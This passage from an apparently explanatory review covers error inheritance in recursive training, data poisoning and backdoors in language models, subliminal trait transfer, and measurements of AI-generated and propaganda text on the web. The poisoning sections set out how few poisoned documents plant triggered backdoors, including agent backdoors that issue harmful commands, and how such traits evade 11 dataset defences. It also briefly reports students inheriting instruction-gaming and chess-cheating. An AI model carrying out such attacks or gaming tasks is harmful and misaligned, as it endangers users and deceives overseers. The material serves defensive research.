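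The students translated better than the baselines on average but hallucinated more. They produced 31 per cent more translations that repeat a phrase many times, although the increase varied widely between language pairs and did not occur from Polish to English. They also produced 13.8 per cent more translations unrelated to the source, which the researchers detected by looking for identical output for at least five different source sentences.

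The teachers' outputs seem to be at least partly responsible. When Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teachers on high-quality examples before the teachers generated the students' training data, repetitive hallucinations fell by 55 per cent in the teachers and 59 per cent in their students. Fine-tuning on random examples did not help. But on badly translated training examples, the students produced better translations than either the teachers or the baselines, and they rarely reproduced outputs the teachers had been unsure about.

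**Facts that go out of date.** Le came closest to following false statements through a lineage of models. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they live. Between generations, a set share of the people moved. Le trained the next model on a mixture of new sentences giving the current cities and text from the previous model, which could still give old cities. An old city is like a noisy string in the generation game, except that it was correct when first stated, whereas the game's target never changes.

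The table shows the results with 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10. Some lineages restarted from the pretrained weights in every generation, and others continued from the previous model's weights.

| People who move per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated | Fresh text only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
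| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Models trained only on fresh text gave outdated answers for at most 3 per cent of people. Continuing to train from old weights helped when no facts changed, because each generation added to what the weights already held, but it also kept more outdated facts.

Le explains the restarted lineages with a simple calculation. If fresh text supplies 20 per cent of the facts and copying preserves 80 per cent of the other facts the previous model knew, the share of known facts settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or about 56 per cent. If 10 per cent of facts also change every generation, only 72 per cent of those other facts are both preserved and still true, and the share settles at about 47 per cent. Le measured the two rates in the world where nobody moved and used them to predict accuracy in the changing worlds. The average error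 was 2.3 percentage points for people whom the text mentioned moderately often.

Outdated answers are only some of the false ones. The test takes the most probable of the 50 cities as the answer, so the restarted models were wrong about 81 per cent of people even when nobody moved. Some of these answers may be guesses, and others may repeat a wrong city that an earlier model produced. Only the repeated errors are inherited, but Le's measures do not distinguish them from guesses.

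A student model may also inherit its teacher's tendency to make things up. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards, and attributes some of the new factual errors to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. The effect of distillation during pretraining is unclear. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) notes that Llama-3.2-1B learned from a larger model's predictions at that stage, but that its developers did not explicitly document the effect on hallucination.

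A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an experiment in which a student picked up its teacher's preference for owls from unrelated data, but only when both came from the same base model. Removing false sentences from a teacher's output may therefore not remove all of the teacher's influence on the student.

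### Small models and closed loops

These experiments can isolate the effect of a design choice, such as whether to keep the original data, but they cannot predict how quickly a commercial model would deteriorate. Most of the models trained over several generations have between 9 million and one billion parameters. Larger models may retain more rare facts, but they may also reproduce errors more faithfully.

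In most of these experiments, each model trains on the previous model's output without any selection. On the web, people choose which outputs to post and correct some of them, other models contribute text, and developers filter what they collect. This selection could remove false statements, as a good checker did in the eigenvalue experiment, or rare but true ones, as Le's confidence filter removed rare words.

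Experiments with a single round of training avoid the closed loop but cannot show whether errors accumulate. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found in large-scale pretraining runs that the effect of synthetic text depended on its kind. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text in a small fine-tuning test, but none of that text came from a model that had itself trained on generated data.

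## Experiments in which training data are poisoned

In a poisoning experiment, researchers write the bad examples themselves, so they can measure how many it takes to change a model. This is harder in most experiments on recursive training, where the number of false generated examples is unknown. For backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears in the input, the best evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed is roughly constant, regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data. The effect of some other kinds of poison depends on their share of the data, and in one recent set of experiments, adding clean examples made the poison more effective.

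### A constant number of documents

Early experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Models of every size trained on the same amount of text, so the results don't show whether the share of poisoned documents or their number mattered.

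Developers train larger models on more text. Under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. An attacker who had to control 0.1 per cent of them would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attacks required a constant share of the data, they would get harder as models grew.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker can change that many training documents and wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination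 three times, which produced 72 models.

The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. This is not very useful to an attacker, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They compared the perplexity of the model's continuations, which is high for gibberish, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

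With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table gives this amount as a share of the training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
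| 600 million parameters, usual data | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters, usual data | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 43 from the first row to the last, from one token in 14,000 to one in 620,000, while the attack works about equally well. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Every model had seen about half of the poisoned documents halfway through its training, so this too suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters.

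In these runs, larger models were trained on more data. Larger models may learn more from each document, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and twice the usual data separate the effects of model size and data size, but only over a fourfold range of data.

### Fine-tuning and other variations

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a wider range of clean data sizes. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

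The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest. According to a curve they fitted to these results, the largest dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples than the smallest. They warn that the form of such curves depends heavily on the choices made in fitting them.

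They also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from saved checkpoints and planted the same German backdoor. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when their share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference either. Checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through training all learned the backdoor after four batches of only poisoned examples.

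Other details of training did change the number required:

- Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.
- With GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16 raised the number required from 20 to 90.
- In fine-tuning, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data.

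The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one backdoor and one way of training. Four Pythia batches contain about 4,000 examples, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo attack needed fewer than 100. Across these settings, the number of poisoned examples required barely grows with the amount of clean data. Even the certified vote of 500 models described earlier withstands only about 250 insertions.

Souly and colleagues studied a narrow set of backdoors, and they note that more complex behaviour may require more poisoned data. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the full post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so they do not claim to have demonstrated a complete attack.

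### Backdoors in AI agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, included post-training in their experiments. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, and aims to make an AI agent issue a harmful command on its user's computer when a trigger appears.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same request, which is an easier standard to meet than success at the first attempt.

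| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker places in the input | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never issued the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and their scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of clean models.

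The rare-string attack became much weaker at lower shares. In single runs of the largest model, it succeeded on 20 per cent of requests at a share of 0.1 per cent, 0.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the small rise from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent to noise. The lowest share was 2,500 documents with about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish.

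This supports Souly and colleagues' warning that other behaviours may take more poison to instil. It does not settle whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so the number and the share fell together.

### False claims without a trigger

A backdoor differs from a noisy string in the generation game because its effect depends on a trigger. Poisoned text that is false or one-sided but has no trigger is more like a noisy string.

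In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the poison consists of short passages that favour one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing such passages. They then tested each model on pairs of new statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's version the higher probability. Models trained without the poison did so slightly more than half the time.

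Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data and trained larger models on more text, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated for each model. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three pairs of rivals, as percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
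|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At a share of 0.001 per cent, the shift after pretraining is almost four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the second and third rows have similar shifts and similar numbers of poisoned tokens, even though their shares differ tenfold. The number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect better than the share does, at least until the shift levels off just below 20 points. Model size also varies between these rows, so the comparison is only suggestive.

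Medical misinformation is even closer to the theory's noisy strings, because the statements are plainly false. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre whose researchers ran the study, replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been trained on the misinformation.

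The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of known medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. That figure does not measure how often the checker flags correct statements.

The medical result is stated as a share of one collection, so it does not show whether an attacker would need more false documents in a larger one. A larger collection would contain more true statements about a well-covered disease, and these contradict the false ones. Clean text does not contradict a backdoor in this way, because it does not contain the trigger.

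### Damage to overall quality

A different question is how much poison lowers the general quality of a model's text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. They used larger shares than most backdoor studies and found that the damage approximately follows a power law:

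Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

The constant C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained, and a is generally not a whole number. Halder and colleagues show why this is surprising. If the training loss varies smoothly, a small share ε of poison moves the model's parameters in proportion to ε. The clean model is at the lowest point of its loss, where the curve is flat, so the damage should be proportional to ε², and halving the share should reduce the damage to a quarter.

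Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in real data. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples is harmed less by poison but loses some of this information. In a simplified model of this trade-off, the exponent depends on how common extreme examples are and on whether the data is plentiful compared with the number of parameters. In one setting of the model, dividing the poisoned share by ten reduces the damage to about 3 per cent of its former level if data is plentiful, but only to about 22 per cent if the number of parameters grows in step with the data.

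These results are compatible with a backdoor requiring a constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would hardly change the average quality of a model's text, and a test on clean text would not include the trigger.

### What later clean training removes

Clean training after the poison sometimes removes nearly all of its effect and sometimes almost none.

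| Experiment | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor in Pythia | 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers | almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues, German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 examples of the same kind | a success rate below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful answers from Llama | 100,000 harmless examples | almost nothing |
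| Graf and colleagues, preference in the largest model | chat and safety examples | 2.6 of 19.0 percentage points |
| Hu and colleagues, harmful commands from the largest model, ordinary trigger | preference training and reinforcement learning, after instruction tuning | a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 92.0% before |

The first two tests favour the defender, because the clean examples train the model against the specific behaviour the backdoor produces. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples that counter it. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain Pythia on ordinary clean text, the backdoor faded only slowly. They also note that in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

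The effect of model size is also unclear. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the preference in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept the backdoor better. The studies differ in the behaviour, the trigger, the amount of training text and the post-training, so they do not show which difference explains the opposite trends.

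### Poison in text written by another model

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that training on another model's output strongly resists existing poisoning attacks, mainly because the questions developers use to generate the data rarely resemble the poison, so a poisoned model rarely reproduces it. But the paper also presents a modified attack that makes poisoned content appear in answers to clean questions. Models trained on those answers were affected about as much as the original poisoned model.

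Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training on them, which also gives uneven protection against poisoning. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rephrasing removed the poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false or one-sided claims remained.

In these cases the poison is still visible in the text. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, it is not. The owl preference mentioned earlier is an example. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

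1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

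The main control is to change the student's base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the lists contained a hidden message about owls that any model could decode, it should have affected Qwen too. The signal seems to lie instead in small changes to the teacher's choice of numbers, which affect animal preferences only in a model with similar internal connections. Nief and colleagues cite supporting work by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the effect disappeared when training ignored the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions.

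Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. They studied *LoRA*, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer depended strongly on the size of this addition, called its *rank*. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, while very low or high ranks gave little transfer. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that AI research agents asked to explore the subject also found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased.

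Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and none in Llama 3.1. The system prompt also had to match the one used in training. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the training prompt, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt.

### More complex traits and other model families

A liking for an animal is a simple trait that a prompt can produce just as easily. Dubiński and colleagues tested harder cases, using a teacher and student built on the same base model.

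| Trait of the teacher | Training data for the student | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% for a student of the ordinary model |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | number lists | French in 23.5% of answers | 0% with male names |
| Cheats at computer chess | number lists | cheats in 58.3% of games | at most 7.3% for students of other teachers |

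The letter-counting comparison is especially well controlled, because the main and control students trained on answers to the same questions with the same settings. Changing which weights were trained raised the main student's accuracy to 59.8 per cent, still far below its teacher's 95.2 per cent.

In the French and chess experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of only the tokens it chose. A developer distilling its own model has these probabilities, but text collected from the web does not include them. In another test, on predicting the outputs of a small neural network, the student partly learned the task from the probabilities but learned only the format of the answers from the text alone.

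Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's offers less protection when the data is ordinary language. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's short answers to everyday requests. They instructed the teacher to be favourable towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and filtered out all recognisable references to it. Students from other model families still picked up the attitude, though to very different degrees. With data from a Gemma teacher and Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded in 74 per cent of tests on a Llama model and 96 per cent on a Qwen model, but only 6 per cent on a newer Gemma model. The success rate was zero for students trained on clean data.

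Draganov and colleagues then tested 11 defences applied to the dataset. In one, a language model that knew the target and the exact poisoning method picked out suspicious examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. None of the 11 consistently stopped the transfer. Audits of the trained model sometimes revealed the transferred attitude, but they were less successful when it depended on a trigger.

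In this experiment, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that the attitude had no trigger, so the clean answers trained the student on the same kind of request as the poisoned ones and pulled it back towards its normal behaviour.

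### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can produce a backdoor that the poisoned data alone do not. They told a Qwen teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on these lists and 100,000 more that the ordinary model had written for other users answered in German in 72 per cent of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the other tests.

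A student that trained for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still never answered in German, so longer training was not the reason. The name was essential, because when the researchers removed all names from the data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any influence from German, so only the name is left to explain the difference. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that the student shows is

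L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)).

p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises L to 76 per cent, while adding any number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3 per cent. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did bring the German answers back to zero.

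The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison, because c/p stays large when p is small, however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean lists, the Qwen student needed about 500 poisoned ones. When the total stayed at 30,000, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all were clean or all were poisoned. In this case, neither the number nor the share of poisoned lists is enough alone to predict the outcome.

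Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data outside subliminal learning. A small image classifier trained on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and the wrong label "7" misread 9.8 per cent of patched digits other than 7 as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the figure to 60.5 per cent. In another test, a student model trained on examples of a model gaming its instructions gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under the prompt used in training. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when clean examples made up most of the data.

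Clean data has weakened poison in other experiments. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Clarke and colleagues, found that ordinary subliminal learning almost stops when a quarter of the data comes from a teacher without the trait. Their data had no trigger to set the poisoned examples apart. Clarke and colleagues observed some transfer with full fine-tuning, which suggests that LoRA is not strictly necessary, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued.

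All the language experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* fine-tuned small models, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining. If it does, the common safety check of training a model on a suspicious dataset alone would be unreliable. A developer might find nothing wrong and then create the backdoor by mixing the same dataset with clean data.

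## Measurements of model-written and planted text in real data

Researchers can estimate how much of a real corpus is model-written far better than how much of it is false. About a quarter of the pages in a recent web crawl contain model-written text, and the share is growing, but hardly anyone has measured how often that text is wrong. Propagandists also plant false articles on the web. Judging by the audits so far, these articles seem to reach chatbots more through live search than through training.

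### The share of web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how much web content is AI-generated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training text. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

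Detectors miss some model-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones, so the share of flagged pages is not the share of model-written ones. Visokay and colleagues ran the detector Open Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, because models had written very little of the web by then. By this measure, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mix English with another language. On labelled test texts, it caught about 73 per cent of fully generated English text but 36 per cent of generated text in other languages.

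A simple correction uses both error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

If the detector flags 25 per cent of English-only pages, for example, the true share is 20.5/68, or about 30 per cent. The study's statistical model is a more elaborate version of this calculation. For other languages, each page the detector catches represents almost three model-written pages, so the estimate of 17 per cent for non-English pages depends heavily on a detection rate measured on text from 2023-era models.

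Model-written text is unevenly spread across sites. The share was 29.5 per cent on .com sites but about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites, and it was 12 per cent on the most linked-to sites compared with 28 per cent on the least linked-to. A developer who favours .gov, .edu or heavily linked sites therefore collects less of it.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied new websites, using the Internet Archive's records of when pages first appeared. He, Ardi and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for whole sites that are mostly model-written.

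| Study | What it counts | Date | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
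| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | English sites first archived in that period | first half of 2025 | 25% |
| He and colleagues | English sites first archived in that period | early 2026 | 21% |

Two differences could explain most of the gap between the second and third rows, which both come from running Open Pangram on English pages from the same archive, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 58 per cent of the total, and they correct for the text the detector misses. If the shorter pages are never flagged, their 33 per cent becomes about 19 per cent of all pages, and the detector would catch about 14 per cent of all pages. The rest of the gap may come from the cut-off score. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, the researchers chose a cut-off that matched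 the results of a commercial detector, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT.

The fourth row matters more for a developer adding new text to an old corpus, because a crawl mixes old pages with new ones, and model output makes up a larger share of the new text than of the crawl as a whole. The 35 per cent figure is less certain than the others, though, because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carried a publication date.

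### Scientific writing

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) compares earlier studies and estimates that about 10 per cent of papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, contain LLM-assisted text. This fits a survey from early 2024, in which 9 per cent of researchers reported using language models frequently for writing.

*SnapJudge* (2026) looked for model-written mathematical proofs in papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post their work. Its detector flagged 17.6 per cent of proofs by August 2026. It flagged only 0.008 per cent of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, or one in 12,500, so almost none of the 17.6 per cent should be false alarms. However, the detector's threshold was very strict, so it may have missed many generated proofs.

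### Finding generated text in a corpus

A developer who wants to remove generated text needs a detector with a low false-positive rate. In an example from He and colleagues, 5 per cent of websites are mostly model-written. If a detector caught all of these but also flagged 1 per cent of the other sites, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be false positives.

Their solution is to judge a site by 15 of its pages. Binoculars scores each page by how predictable the text is to a pair of language models, and a simple classifier then labels the site based on the distribution of the 15 scores. With one page per site, the method missed about 15 per cent of generated sites in tests. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.12 per cent of human-written ones. One of the wrongly flagged sites hosts the Bible, which is predictable to language models because it appears so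 often in their training data.

The method fails to detect text from the newest models. Wix overhauled its AI website builder in September 2026, and *DeGenTWeb* detected none of 67 sites made with the new version. It also missed every site that the researchers generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. They identified all 67 Wix sites using a commercial detector from Pangram, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The apparent fall from 25 to 21 per cent in the table may therefore reflect model-written text becoming harder to detect rather than less common.

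Ordinary quality filters do not reliably remove generated text either. He and colleagues classified only sites with at least 15 pages that passed a filter designed for selecting training data, so every generated site they found had pages that the filter accepted. A site's age does not guarantee that people wrote its text. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14 per cent had clearly more machine-like text afterwards, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

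Myakala and colleagues try to score a whole corpus before training, without knowing which model wrote the generated part. *SynthSentry* measures vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about the text, then computes how far these values are from those of a clean sample. In tests with 12 clean and 12 generated documents at a time, it scored a random generated document above a random clean one 81 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the generator.

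The first version of the score flagged repetitive human writing too often. With a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean samples, it flagged 21 per cent of encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. Setting the threshold on a separate set of clean documents cut this to about 4 per cent, although the samples came from templates rather than real contracts or medical notes. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared the score with Binoculars. On deliberately crude generated text, vocabulary variety alone ranked the corpora slightly better than the full score did.

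### How much of the text is false

None of these shares is a noise rate. A model may have polished a correct article, and people write false ones without help.

*Beyond speculation* (2025) reports that, in a set of news items people had labelled as real or fake, models had written or modified 2.6 per cent of the real items and 3.3 per cent of the fake ones. If that is typical, knowing that a model wrote an item does little to help readers judge whether it is true. However, both figures are small and come from a period when far less model-written news circulated.

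Dolezal and colleagues compared the share of model-written text in each month's new websites with the share of factual errors and found no significant relationship. However, model-written sites resembled one another in content more than other sites did, which suggests a loss of variety.

The result on errors is weak evidence that generated text is as accurate as human text. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the fact-check covered only about 250 websites, or fewer than eight for each of the 33 months. If model-written sites were wrong 5 percentage points more often than others, a rise in their share from zero to 35 per cent would raise the overall error rate by less than 2 points, which is too small a change to detect with eight sites a month. The check also covered only statements that someone could clearly refute, so it missed vague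 and unverifiable ones.

### Text planted for models to learn

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

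The Alliance for Securing Democracy attributes this to the articles entering training data, but the audit does not establish that. A chatbot with web search can find an article and repeat it without any change to the model. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's own statement, which refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data".

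In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with four chatbots and 13 questions, collecting 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. All 34 answers with such citations came from narrow questions on details that mainstream outlets had not covered, rather than from questions about widely debunked claims. They attribute these citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources are scarce, so a search returns whatever exists.

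Their argument is convincing about the citations, which come from search, but less so about training, because a model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without citing anything. A claim planted in training data might also work best where few other documents contradict it, so both explanations predict that models will repeat more false claims about obscure topics. Asking the same questions with search switched off would better distinguish the two explanations.

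Later audits found higher rates. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The questions covered topics chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage, so the rate applies to these data voids and not to ordinary use. GDI, which studies disinformation, also blames search. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a single sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting false material where chatbots will find it. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

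The evidence that some propagandists want to reach training data is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots, including through the chatbots' training data. One plan for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages. The agency also planned imitations of Wikipedia for Armenia, and at least three went online before the hosting company blocked them.

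At least one developer has responded by removing the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its language model's training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). The developer believes it was the first to filter out propaganda in this way.

### Which noise regime this suggests

The theorems distinguish three cases: a finite number of false strings, a noise rate that tends to zero, and a noise rate that stays constant. The first fits the measurements worst, because new text from models, people and propagandists keeps appearing.

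To see what a vanishing rate would require, suppose that models write a share m of new text, that a share e of their text is false, and that a share h of human text is false. The false share of new text is then

me + (1 − m)h.

With m at 24 per cent, e at 10 per cent and h at 5 per cent, the noise rate is 6.2 per cent. If m rises to 50 per cent, the rate becomes 7.5 per cent. If e and h are equal, growth in model-written text does not change the rate. For the rate to vanish, new text from both sources would have to become almost free of errors, unless one source disappeared. Nothing in these studies suggests that this is happening, so a roughly constant rate is the more natural assumption, though nobody yet knows how high it is.

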